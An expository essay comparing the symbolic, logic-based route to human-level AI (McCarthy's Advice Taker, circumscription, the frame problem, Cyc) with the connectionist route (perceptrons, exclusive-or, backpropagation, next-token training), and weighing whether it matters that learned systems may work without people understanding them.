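# Symbolic and Connectionist Routes to Human-Level AI: Which Arrives First, and Whether Understanding Matters

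## What the two routes are and what is in dispute

Human-level AI is a machine that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people can. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s by two broad routes. In the first, people work out what a machine needs to know and write it down in symbols that a computer can manipulate. In the second, people build a system that can change, score its attempts, and use repeated adjustment to find a solution that nobody wrote. Researchers disagree about which route will reach human-level AI first, and about whether it matters that the second may do so without anyone knowing how the finished machine works.

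John McCarthy (1927–2011), the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, worked on the first route for five decades and still expected more than one approach to succeed. McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, saw no need to decide between the approaches: "it is more a race". The article came out in a journal in 2007, although it describes a paper of 1959 as almost forty years old, which puts the writing in the late 1990s. He used the same image in a set of questions and answers for general readers. "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking," wrote McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*

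McCarthy favoured the logic route, and his reason is the root of the dispute. In the slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) argued that if the logic route reaches human level, people will have learned how to represent the information that is available for achieving goals. A learning or evolutionary system might reach the same performance "without the understanding". He was blunter in another, undated slide deck, *Roads to Human Level AI?*, where he called logic the "loftier objective" because if it succeeds "we will understand intelligence". He added that the robots would understand it too, but in this dispute "understanding" means people's grasp of how a system or a result works, never the machine's own comprehension.

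### Two small tasks, four ways of doing them

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules that people write and can read. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career on the rival approach, described it fairly in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* as a machine that stores facts as unambiguous expressions, along with rules that it applies to those facts to get new ones. For such a program to recognise a cat in a photograph, a programmer has to specify what a cat looks like. The program might search for two pointed ears above two eyes, then check for whiskers, then rule out foxes. When it fails on a cat seen from behind, the programmer can find the rule that failed and then has to write another.

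Logical AI is McCarthy's form of symbolic AI. Everything the program knows, including its goals, takes the form of sentences in mathematical logic, and the program acts on what it infers from them. McCarthy, in *Programs with Common Sense*, the 1959 paper that launched the approach, used a trip to the airport as the example. In plain English the sentences would run roughly like this:

- I am at my desk, and my desk is at home.
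- My car is at home.
- I can walk from one place at home to another.
- I can drive my car from home to the airport.
- I want to be at the airport.

The program infers from these premises that walking to the car and then driving will achieve the goal, so it does both. Anyone can read the premises and follow the reasoning. If the plan fails because the car is at the mechanic's, a person can point to the one premise that was false.

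Connectionism builds intelligence from networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned from examples. To make a cat detector, the builders label many thousands of photographs "cat" or "not a cat" instead of writing a description of a cat. Each photograph enters the network as a list of numbers for the brightness of its dots. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and passes a result on, until the network produces a single number that classifies the photograph. The strengths are random at first, so the classifications are useless. After each batch of photographs, a procedure changes every strength slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network also classifies new photographs correctly. The finished detector is a very long list of numbers, none of them labelled with a feature such as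 whiskers. Such a system is opaque, meaning that it works although nobody can say in useful terms how it produces its results.

An evolutionary method makes variants of a candidate, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. For the airport trip, it could start with a few hundred random strings of actions, most of them nonsensical, such as "drive the desk, walk to the airport, sit down". A scoring program runs each string in a simulated town and measures how close to the airport it ends and how long it takes. The computer keeps the best strings and makes new ones from them by changing a step or by joining the first half of one to the second half of another. Eventually "walk to the car, drive to the airport" appears and gets the highest score. McCarthy described one branch of this work, genetic programming, as mating random programs and selecting the fittest over millions of generations.

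The evolved plan for the airport is easy to read, so an evolutionary method does not always produce an opaque system, though a long evolved program may be hard to read. Even the short plan was found without anyone needing to know why it works. The last two approaches can both be called evolution-like learning, because the makers supply a score and a way of making adjustments, and the solution comes from repeating the process. Neural training and evolutionary methods differ a good deal in how they pick the next adjustment, which affects their speed, but they are alike on McCarthy's point about understanding.

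### McCarthy drew his line elsewhere

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy described a race between simulating the human intellect, which would need successes in psychology and neurophysiology, and studying the problems that the world presents to anything trying to achieve goals. This was not strictly a race between symbols and networks. The 2007 questions and answers call the two approaches "biological" and "phenomenal". *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (McCarthy, 2005), an abstract for a Stanford talk, has much the same pair, with imitation of human neurophysiology as one of the two. *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy's lecture draft from the late 1980s, has three approaches because it counts the nervous system and human psychology separately.

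The remarks about the race and about understanding, which people naturally quote together, divide the field in slightly different ways. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote symbolic programs that followed the steps of human problem solvers, and McCarthy cited their work under the imitation of people, where he also put neural nets. The 2004 slides put genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary methods, on the engineering side, next to logic. The difference matters little for the main contest, because both divisions put neural networks and logic on opposite sides.

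Calling neural networks an imitation of biology is somewhat awkward. The cat detector above takes its general plan from nerve cells, but its builders could make it without studying brains. It differs from the airport program in that it was learned rather than written, and the later argument has mostly been about that difference.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of a thinking machine that its builders cannot fully explain is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine, answering typed questions, tries to pass for a person. Turing wanted to admit a machine "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors" because they had built it by largely experimental methods. He then restricted the game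 to digital computers because a rule that allowed every technique might also have let in a human being grown from a single cell.

Turing returned to the experimental method at the end of the paper. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was discarded. He thought a quicker method was desirable, and suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program.

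Nobody would get the child right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another, and Turing matched this procedure to evolution item by item:

| Building a child machine | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to the machine | Mutations |
| Judgment of the experimenter | Natural selection |

Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter does not have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. Such diagnosis requires understanding the machine at least in part. Yet Turing also predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to foresee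 the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. His two predictions are in slight tension, because the less the teacher understands the machine, the less they can improve it by diagnosis and the more they must rely on trial and scoring.

Turing saw learning and logic as compatible. One version of the child machine would have a complete system of logical inference built in. If it was told that the teacher says to do the homework, and that everything the teacher says is true, it would derive the instruction and start on the homework. He also wanted to teach the machine in a symbolic language because rewards and punishments carry very little information. A pupil who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit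 many times before getting it right. In other writings, Turing came close to the connectionist picture. As Proudfoot (2017) recounts, he began from an "unorganised" machine, largely random in construction, which training would organise, and he supposed that an infant's cortex was a machine of this kind.

McCarthy was less hostile to all this than his preference for logic might suggest. Of the machine that learns as a child does, he wrote that "eventually, it will be made to work", though the programs of the time could not learn much of what a child gets from physical experience, or understand language well enough to learn much by reading. He objected to starting the machine as a blank sheet. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (2007) argued that a billion years of evolution have given babies useful expectations, such as that a solid object goes on existing when it is out of sight, and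 that a robot child should start with them too. He also claimed Turing for his own side. In a lecture of the late 1980s, which mentions connectionism as a "gamble", he said that among the senior scientists who had thought about the problem early on, only Turing had proposed the line of research that produced AI's main results. He meant Turing's insight that the way to proceed was to program computers. Someone who trains networks can claim Turing too, because the same paper by Turing describes the child machine a few pages later.

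### Arriving first and being worth more

The dispute involves two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a prediction that one route, learning or logic, will reach human-level AI before the other. Events can settle this if people agree on what counts as human-level AI, but they may not. McCarthy called Turing's game a one-sided test because a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but an intelligent machine might fail because it doesn't know enough about people. He also noted that a rather dumb program can easily fool some judges. The second claim is that a human-level machine of one kind would be worth more than a human-level machine of the other kind, which doesn't depend on which arrives first.

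A program made of legible rules does not automatically provide understanding, as chess shows. By the time McCarthy wrote his answers for general readers, chess programs had reached grandmaster level, but in his account they did so by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He also thought the competitive and commercial side of computer chess had pushed out its use as a scientific subject, as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and put their efforts into breeding winners. People had written these programs, rather than training them, and could read every line. Yet reading them did not reveal the mechanisms that let a person play well while examining very few positions, which was the understanding McCarthy wanted.

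A person can therefore believe that learning will reach human-level AI first and that logic would still be the better route. McCarthy defined AI as both a science and an engineering discipline, and engineers and scientists judge success differently. An engineer needs only a machine that works, but a scientist who wants to know what intelligence consists of would still have to explain an opaque machine, though it would be somewhat easier to experiment on than a brain. Medicine has often been in this position. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and the explanation was still worth having.

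The preference and the prediction are partly connected, though. McCarthy observed that programs in his day had only those abilities whose mechanisms their designers "understand well enough to put in programs". The logic route therefore requires understanding as well as offering it. Somebody has to work out how each ability can be done before a machine can have it, whereas a learning system needs only examples or a score. The understanding that would make the logical machine more valuable is thus also a reason to expect it later. McCarthy could accept this without changing his position, since he had said only that a learning or evolutionary system *might* reach human-level AI without the understanding.

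He could not count on the understanding that the logic route was supposed to bring, because his sentence about that route starts with an "if". If nobody ever reaches human-level AI that way, the understanding will have to come from somewhere else or will not come at all. Someone who prefers logic but bets on learning has to say what the understanding is good for, how long it would be worth waiting for, and whether people could get it more easily by analyzing the learned machine afterwards.

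## The logic route, stating knowledge in sentences

McCarthy's first design for the logic route was the Advice Taker, which he proposed in 1958 before writing any of it. An ordinary program is a list of commands, and changing its behaviour requires finding the right command and altering it. People mostly instruct each other by describing a situation and adding a few words about what they want. The Advice Taker would accept such descriptions, so someone could improve it by giving it a new fact, with little knowledge of how it worked or what facts it already contained. By McCarthy's definition, such a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of immediate consequences from the new fact and the facts it already contains.

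### From premises to an action

The trip to the airport shows how a deduction can end in an action. In McCarthy's notation, `at(I, desk)` means that I am at my desk. Besides the premises already given in plain English, he put both home and the airport in the county. A general rule lets the program infer that whatever is at the desk is also at home. Two more rules cover travel: I can walk between any two spots in a "walkable" place, and I can drive between any two spots in a "drivable" place if I am at the car and the car is at the starting point. Home is walkable, the county is drivable, and the goal is `want(at(I, airport))`. The deduction then runs roughly as follows:

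1. The desk and the car are both at home, so I can walk from one to the other.
2. If I do, I will be at the car.
3. Once I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport, because both are in the county.
4. If I do, I will be at the airport.
5. Walking and then driving achieves something I want, so `do(go(desk, car, walking))`.

The program derives the last line the same way as the others, but it also carries out any conclusion that begins with `do`. Walking to the car creates a new situation, and the program reasons again from there.

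Few of the seventeen premises concern this trip. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to start the machine with a sentence like "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport", since nobody remembers a separate sentence for every pair of places. Covering a county with a hundred places would take 9,900 such sentences.

McCarthy eventually wanted a program that learned from experience as well as people do. He started with programs that could be told facts because he believed that for a program to learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, improved by adjusting the weight it gave to each feature of a position, but no such adjustment would lead it to an abstract principle of strategy. Other researchers had suggested letting a machine try out arbitrary behaviours, coded as nerve nets or simple programs. McCarthy objected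 that hardly any of those behaviours would be interesting, and that a small change in an idea might require a complicated change in the code. He compared this to an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints, where a mutation would usually produce a wart, parts that didn't join up, or a plan from which no animal could grow. When knowledge is stated in sentences, a new idea can be added as another sentence. McCarthy's objection is strong against blind variation but weaker against a method that can calculate which way to adjust.

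### Why ordinary logic is not enough

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It holds because a proof relies only on the premises it uses, so extra ones cannot invalidate it. This suits mathematics but not everyday reasoning, where new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. For example, a plan to drive to the airport is sensible until someone mentions that the car has a flat tyre.

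One remedy would be to write the exceptions into the rule. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy tried this with a rowboat, which people can use to cross a river if the oars are present, unbroken, fit the rowlocks, and so on through a list that anyone can lengthen. He called the difficulty of completing such a list the qualification problem. To show how bad it gets, he imagined posing a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce" who proposes walking to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If you exclude bridges, he suggests a helicopter, and if you tell him the answer, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

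McCarthy proposed circumscription to deal with exceptions. It is a rule for conjecturing that the only exceptions are those the known facts require. A new fact can overturn the conjecture, so logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic.

### Tweety and the penguins

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, argued in 1982 that logic was unsuitable for common sense, citing what became the standard example, the endless exceptions to the rule that birds can fly. McCarthy (1982) responded in *A Bird Can Fly*. His later versions use a predicate `ab`, for "abnormal". Since everything is abnormal in some way, `ab` applies to one numbered aspect of a thing at a time, so a bird that cannot fly can still count as having normal feathers.

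| | Axiom | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x)` | Things don't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 1. |
| 2 | `bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x))` | Birds are abnormal in aspect 1. |
| 3 | `bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)` | Birds fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 2. |
| 4 | `penguin(x) → ab(aspect2(x))` | Penguins are abnormal in aspect 2. |
| 5 | `penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x)` | Penguins don't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 3. |

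Suppose someone adds that Tweety is a bird. Ordinary logic can't tell us whether Tweety flies, because Tweety might be abnormal in aspect 2. Circumscription keeps the set of abnormal aspects as small as the axioms allow. If A stands for all the axioms and facts together (including one that keeps the aspects distinct), it adds this condition:

`∀ab′ flies′ penguin′ [A(ab′, flies′, penguin′) ∧ ∀z(ab′(z) → ab(z)) → ∀z(ab(z) ↔ ab′(z))]`

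The primed predicates are alternative choices of which things are abnormal, which fly and which are penguins, while the set of birds stays fixed. The condition means that no alternative can satisfy all the axioms with only some of the original abnormalities.

Axiom 2 forces Tweety to be abnormal in aspect 1. Nothing forces an abnormality in aspect 2, so Tweety has none, and by axiom 3 Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety is a penguin, axiom 4 forces an abnormality in aspect 2, which blocks axiom 3. Nothing forces one in aspect 3, so by axiom 5 Tweety doesn't fly, and the added fact has reversed the conclusion without any change to the axioms.

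The result depends on which predicates may vary. If the penguins stay fixed too, as in McCarthy's 2004 slides, the axioms imply that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins, but they leave open whether Tweety flies until someone specifies whether Tweety is a penguin. If the penguins may vary, as above, the program concludes that there are no penguins unless it is told of one. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1985) lists a similar conclusion, about ostriches, among the unwanted ones.

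McCarthy found a worse case shortly before his deadline. It replaces the penguin axioms with axioms for canaries, which fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 3, and the only known fact is that Tweety is a canary. Tweety is then abnormal in aspect 1 if it flies and in aspect 3 if it doesn't. Circumscription doesn't favor either abnormality, though a child would say that Tweety flies. McCarthy could fix this by ranking the abnormalities, but he had no general method for choosing the ranks. He also acknowledged that no reasoning program yet used circumscription. He had checked the bird example, with ostriches as the exception, in an early proof assistant, but had to supply the crucial definitions himself.

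### Did the car stay at home?

The 1959 axioms also had no good way to describe a sequence of events, so McCarthy developed the situation calculus. A situation is a snapshot of part of the world, and `result(e, s)` is the situation that follows when event `e` happens in situation `s`. A program can then reason about what will be true after someone walks to the car and after they drive away.

But the program must also infer what will still be true. In *Getting to the Airport*, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues asked how it can infer that the car is still at home when I have finished walking to it. Someone could add a sentence stating that walking doesn't move the car, another that it doesn't change the car's colour, and another that it doesn't move the airport. With fifty kinds of event and a hundred properties, most of which any given event leaves alone, this would take nearly five thousand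 sentences. The frame problem is how to describe what actions change without listing everything they leave unchanged.

McCarthy responded by treating change as abnormal. In a world of toy blocks, an object keeps its location and colour unless something is abnormal, and moving or painting it creates the relevant abnormality. Two general axioms then replace a long list. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this could go wrong, using an example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a victim. We expect the victim to die, which is an abnormal change. But the axioms also permit a history in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. That history also contains an abnormal change, so minimising abnormality cannot decide between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* ranks this "Yale shooting problem" among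 the most troublesome barriers to progress.

Researchers made progress, and by 2004 McCarthy considered the frame problem and its relatives "significantly solved" in the situation calculus. About forty years after the original paper, Lifschitz and colleagues returned to its airport example. They wrote the facts in a newer formal language and used a program called the causal calculator to produce the two-step plan. They also revised McCarthy's idea that a plan follows from the statement of a problem, since calling a taxi might work just as well. A plan is more like one solution to an equation that may have several.

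### The barometer and the boat

These successes still depended on a person deciding in advance what the program should consider. McCarthy called this a bounded informatic situation. People face what he called the common sense informatic situation, where nobody can say beforehand which facts will matter.

He illustrated the difference with a physics exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. A student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. Anyone marking these answers needs to know about string, janitors and much else, and no list drawn up before the exam would cover every answer.

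A program in this situation needs elaboration tolerance, meaning that someone can add a new fact without rebuilding the program. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) studies this through an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. The usual program describes each state with three digits that count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. It begins at 331, has at most 32 states to search, and soon reaches 000.

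If we add that there is one oar on each bank and that two people in the boat need two oars, a person understands at once that someone should fetch the other oar. The three digits don't represent oars, so a programmer has to redesign the program. McCarthy collected about twenty such changes. In one, a missionary is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. In another, only one missionary and one cannibal can row.

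His own axioms could handle some of these changes with added sentences, including the one about who can row. To let Jesus walk on water, he could edit the rule about the boat's capacity so that it didn't count Jesus, but this required knowing how the rule had been written. He called that "education by brain surgery". He could also add a sentence allowing Jesus to join any group that was able to cross, but he considered this a cheat because it had nothing to do with walking on water. He wanted a logical language as tolerant of additions as English is for a reader with ordinary background knowledge, and acknowledged that he had not produced one. He thought researchers using other methods would have to face the same problem and that "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet".

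### Too many facts and too many inferences

At the 1958 conference where McCarthy presented the Advice Taker, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". McCarthy had fair answers to his complaints about details of the airport example, but the main objection was harder to answer. Bar-Hillel's decisive question, in *Discussion of the Paper*, was how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed. He doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe by whether they were relevant to a given problem.

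McCarthy sketched an answer in which the program would file facts under headings. To get to the airport, it would look first under "wanting to be at the airport", then under "wanting to be somewhere", then under "wanting something", collecting premises as it went. But the flat tyre might be filed under tyres, and the program would need some reason to look there. Lifschitz and colleagues went through Bar-Hillel's objections and could not answer the one about how to find the relevant premises. They chose the premises for their airport program by hand, and said that AI researchers had about as little to offer on the subject as in 1959.

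Having the right premises is not enough either. A general theorem-proving program can combine them in a vast number of ways, and each conclusion can be used in further inferences. People avoid most of this work because they have a sense of which steps are worth trying. McCarthy separated the two difficulties in the 1960s. His *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the epistemological part of AI is about which facts are available and how to represent them, and the heuristic part is about how to use them to solve problems.

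The Advice Taker was supposed to take heuristics as sentences too. For instance, if the missionaries and cannibals all had hats they could exchange, a user should be able to tell the program to look for a solution without hat exchanges, and it should then run as quickly as if nobody had mentioned hats. This was central to the design because otherwise a programmer would have to write a new search method for every new kind of problem. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy admitted that neither he nor anyone else had been able to "get a start on the problem" in almost forty years, though he mentioned a colleague's forthcoming article reporting some progress. He considered heuristics the largest qualitative gap between people and computers, though the speed of computers often hid it.

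### Expert systems

Builders of practical systems could avoid much of this by choosing a small subject. An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as a collection of if-then rules. A car repair system might have a rule that if the engine won't turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is probably flat. Its builders interview mechanics and write down hundreds of such rules. An inference program then compares the rules with the facts of the case, and adds the conclusion of any rule whose conditions hold to those facts. It repeats this until it has a diagnosis, and it can list the rules it used.

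Such a system can be useful within its subject, and the industry built around the technique boomed in the 1980s before it collapsed. But the system's builders have already done the hard part by deciding what could be relevant. If the headlights are dim because they are covered in mud, a system with no rule about mud will still diagnose a battery fault, and it has no general knowledge of mud to use instead.

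### Cyc, the largest test

Doug Lenat (1950–2023), an American AI researcher, concluded that somebody would have to write the general knowledge down. In 1984 he began the Cyc project, the largest attempt to build common sense out of hand-written logic, and he worked on it for the rest of his life. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, reported that Cyc contained tens of millions of assertions, nearly all of them general rules of thumb, and had taken 2,000 person-years of work. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, the labour alone would cost $200 million. A larger team would not have finished sooner, because total output usually fell when Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, tried larger teams.

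The staff found much of the knowledge by reading ordinary text and asking what its writer had taken for granted. If a sentence describes leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, a reader knows the head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff looked for the most general version of each such fact that was still usually true, then wrote it in logic. "Different horses don't share a leg" became a rule that different physical objects don't share physical parts. Without generalising, they would have needed about a hundred million rules to distinguish each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing from every other. Instead, they connected Cyc to the biological classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subdivision of the other.

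Cyc started with the if-then rules of an expert system, but by the late 1980s its builders had moved to a much richer logic that could express beliefs about other people's beliefs. Cyc routinely handles exceptions by collecting the arguments for and against each possible answer and generally ranking the more specific ones higher. A Spaniard named Fred probably speaks Spanish at home, but if most people in his town speak Basque, he probably speaks Basque. McCarthy had wanted a similar ranking for Tweety, and the Cyc team wrote it as working rules without waiting for a complete theory.

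The team made Cyc faster by adding special-purpose reasoners, which was not the solution McCarthy had hoped for. Cyc's general theorem prover could in principle work on anything in the knowledge base, but these reasoners were much faster on particular kinds of problem. One of them answers questions like whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a stored table of what is inside what, instead of chaining through dozens of facts. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided all those steps, and often programmed their shortcut as another reasoner.

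Lenat disclosed in a footnote that over a million queries in a row had called on the general prover as a last resort, and every one had run out of time. About ten years earlier the team had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off", and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. This is probably the project's most telling result. Cyc could reason over a very large body of common sense, but people had to work out the shortcuts and program them one at a time. It still lacked the general reasoner McCarthy had proposed, which would be guided by advice in sentences.

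Cyc did find practical uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine, researchers had found statistical links between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as a mutation that affects a protein and eventually interferes with the bones. Such a chain usually implied something else the researchers could check, like a slightly raised level of vitamin D. Cyc was far quicker at explaining a link already found statistically than at proposing causes unaided.

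Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and its reasoning was often too slow, and they conceded that it could not converse as well as the chatbots of 2023. When a company called Lucid was bringing Cyc to market, Lenat had said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) that programs that excel at Go were very different from programs that could hold long conversations on which people would base decisions about human life. He expected learned systems to be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. Seven years later, learned systems were much better at conversation, but he still did not trust what they said.

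Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" whose main result, if nothing else, was to show the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. He added that he had never managed to use it himself. McCarthy shared Lenat's faith in logic but doubted the strategy. In the 2004 slides, he asked whether adding more axioms of the same kind to Cyc would lead to human-level AI and answered "No", as he did for bigger neural nets.

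### What Cyc's defenders reply

Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could justify its answers in a way that learned systems could not. For example, Cyc can use premises such as "people love their children" and "taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment" to work out whether a man watching his daughter take her first step is smiling. When asked why, it can print every step and the source of every premise, so a person who disagrees can find the premise they dispute. This is the kind of understanding McCarthy hoped for, at least for one answer at a time. It is more doubtful that anybody can grasp tens of millions of assertions and 1,100 reasoners as a whole.

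Lenat and Marcus also argued that some knowledge is too obvious for anyone to write down, so a system that learns from text may miss it. For example, hardly anyone has written that people believe cats can breathe. When they asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes this, it answered incorrectly. The result doesn't show how later systems would do, but at the time it was a reasonable argument for keeping a store of hand-checked common sense.

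Defenders of the logic route respond to the slowness of inference by arguing that the search for one fast, general method was a mistake. Lenat and Marcus described it as a trap that the Cyc team fell into and escaped by building many specialised reasoners. This is a good defence of Cyc as engineering, but it gives less support to the claim that the logic route will reach human-level AI first, since somebody still has to discover and program each specialised method.

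They proposed combining the two kinds of system. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, described the paper, which was Lenat's last, as partly a call for reconciliation between the symbolic tradition and language models. Cyc could check a chatbot's claims, and the chatbot could help with the writing that had taken Cyc's staff four decades. The Cyc team had already used GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logical language. The translation amazed them at first, but on a closer look it had several serious mistakes, including one that made the date the thing touching the object. They still thought it might be close enough for Cyc to repair, which could take less work than having Cyc translate the English by itself.

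## The neural route, adjusting connections to reduce error

Nobody on the neural route has to write down common knowledge as Cyc's staff did. Modern training also avoids the blind variation McCarthy objected to, because it simultaneously calculates which way to change each connection.

### One unit and its learning rule

The strength of a connection is called its weight. The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 if the weighted total of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an output of 1 means "drive to the airport" and the threshold is 2. Each of three inputs is 1 if true and 0 if false: the car works (weight 2), the roads are clear (weight 1) and the tank is empty (weight −3). A working car with fuel gives a total of at least 2, so the output is 1 even in heavy traffic. An empty tank brings the total down to 0 or less, so the output is 0.

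In *The Perceptron*, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt (1958) used such units to model perception. A "retina" of light-sensitive points had random connections to a middle layer of threshold units, which connected to units for the possible responses. In the simplest version, any middle-layer unit that was active during reinforcement gained strength, so the same picture was more likely to get the same response next time.

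The rule that textbooks now call the perceptron rule also uses the correct answer. If `x` is an input, `w` its weight, `y` the unit's output and `d` the desired output, then after each example:

`new w = w + (d − y)·x`

The threshold moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the output is correct, nothing changes. For example, a unit that starts with two weights of 0 and a threshold of 1 can learn "or", which is true when at least one of two inputs is 1. If it is shown the four possible cases in order repeatedly, it makes four mistakes and then no more, ending with both weights and the threshold at 1. The rule always finds suitable weights if any exist.

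### Why one unit is not enough

Sometimes no suitable weights exist. Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, like a staircase light with a switch at each end. Suppose a single unit with weights `w₁` and `w₂` and threshold `θ` could compute it:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so `θ > 0`.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so `w₁ ≥ θ`.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so `w₂ ≥ θ`.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so `w₁ + w₂ < θ`, but lines 2 and 3 make the sum at least `2θ`, which is more than `θ`.

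The contradiction means that no amount of training will help. Minsky and Seymour Papert made such limits famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding two units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Both add the inputs with weights of 1, but unit A has a threshold of 0.5 and unit B a threshold of 1.5. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

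| Inputs | A (at least one) | B (both) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B are called hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. Here a person chose their weights. The perceptron rule could not have set them, because it requires a desired output for each unit, and the task specifies one only for the output unit. In Rosenblatt's machine, the connections into the middle layer were random and were never adjusted.

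### Backpropagation

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed how to train the hidden units too. They replaced the threshold's sudden jump with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. If `x` is now a unit's total input, its output is:

`y = 1/(1 + e^(−x))`

They measured the error as half the squared difference between actual and desired outputs, added up over all outputs and examples. Training then changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error:

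`Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w`

The slope `∂E/∂w` is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises, and `ε` is a small step size. In this method, called gradient descent, the minus sign makes the error fall.

Estimating each slope by nudging one weight and rerunning the network would take a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass, starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers. A hidden unit's share of the error depends on how strongly it affects the units after it, and a weight's share depends on how active the unit feeding into it was.

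A tiny network shows the arithmetic. One input feeds one hidden unit through weight `w = 0.5`, and the hidden unit feeds one output unit through weight `v = 1`. The input is 1, the desired output is 1, and the step size is 1.

1. Going forward, the hidden unit outputs 0.622 and the output unit 0.651. The error is ½ × (0.651 − 1)² = 0.0610.
2. At the output unit, the difference (−0.349) times the slope of the curve (0.227) is −0.0794.
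3. Multiplying this by the hidden unit's output gives the slope for `v`, which is −0.0494.
4. Multiplying −0.0794 by `v` instead, and then by the slope of the hidden unit's curve (0.235), gives −0.0187. The input is 1, so this is also the slope for `w`.
5. The update raises `v` to 1.0494 and `w` to 0.5187.

On the next run the output is 0.659 and the error is 0.0582. Training repeats this with more weights and more examples. It can in principle get stuck at a point where every small change increases the error, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely did much harm, and did so only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections provided ways around such points.

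### From the next word to the right answer

The same procedure trains a language model on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text reads "I took a taxi to the airport" and the network gave "airport" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. With a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over a huge collection of text, which needs no labels because the right answer is the token that actually comes next.

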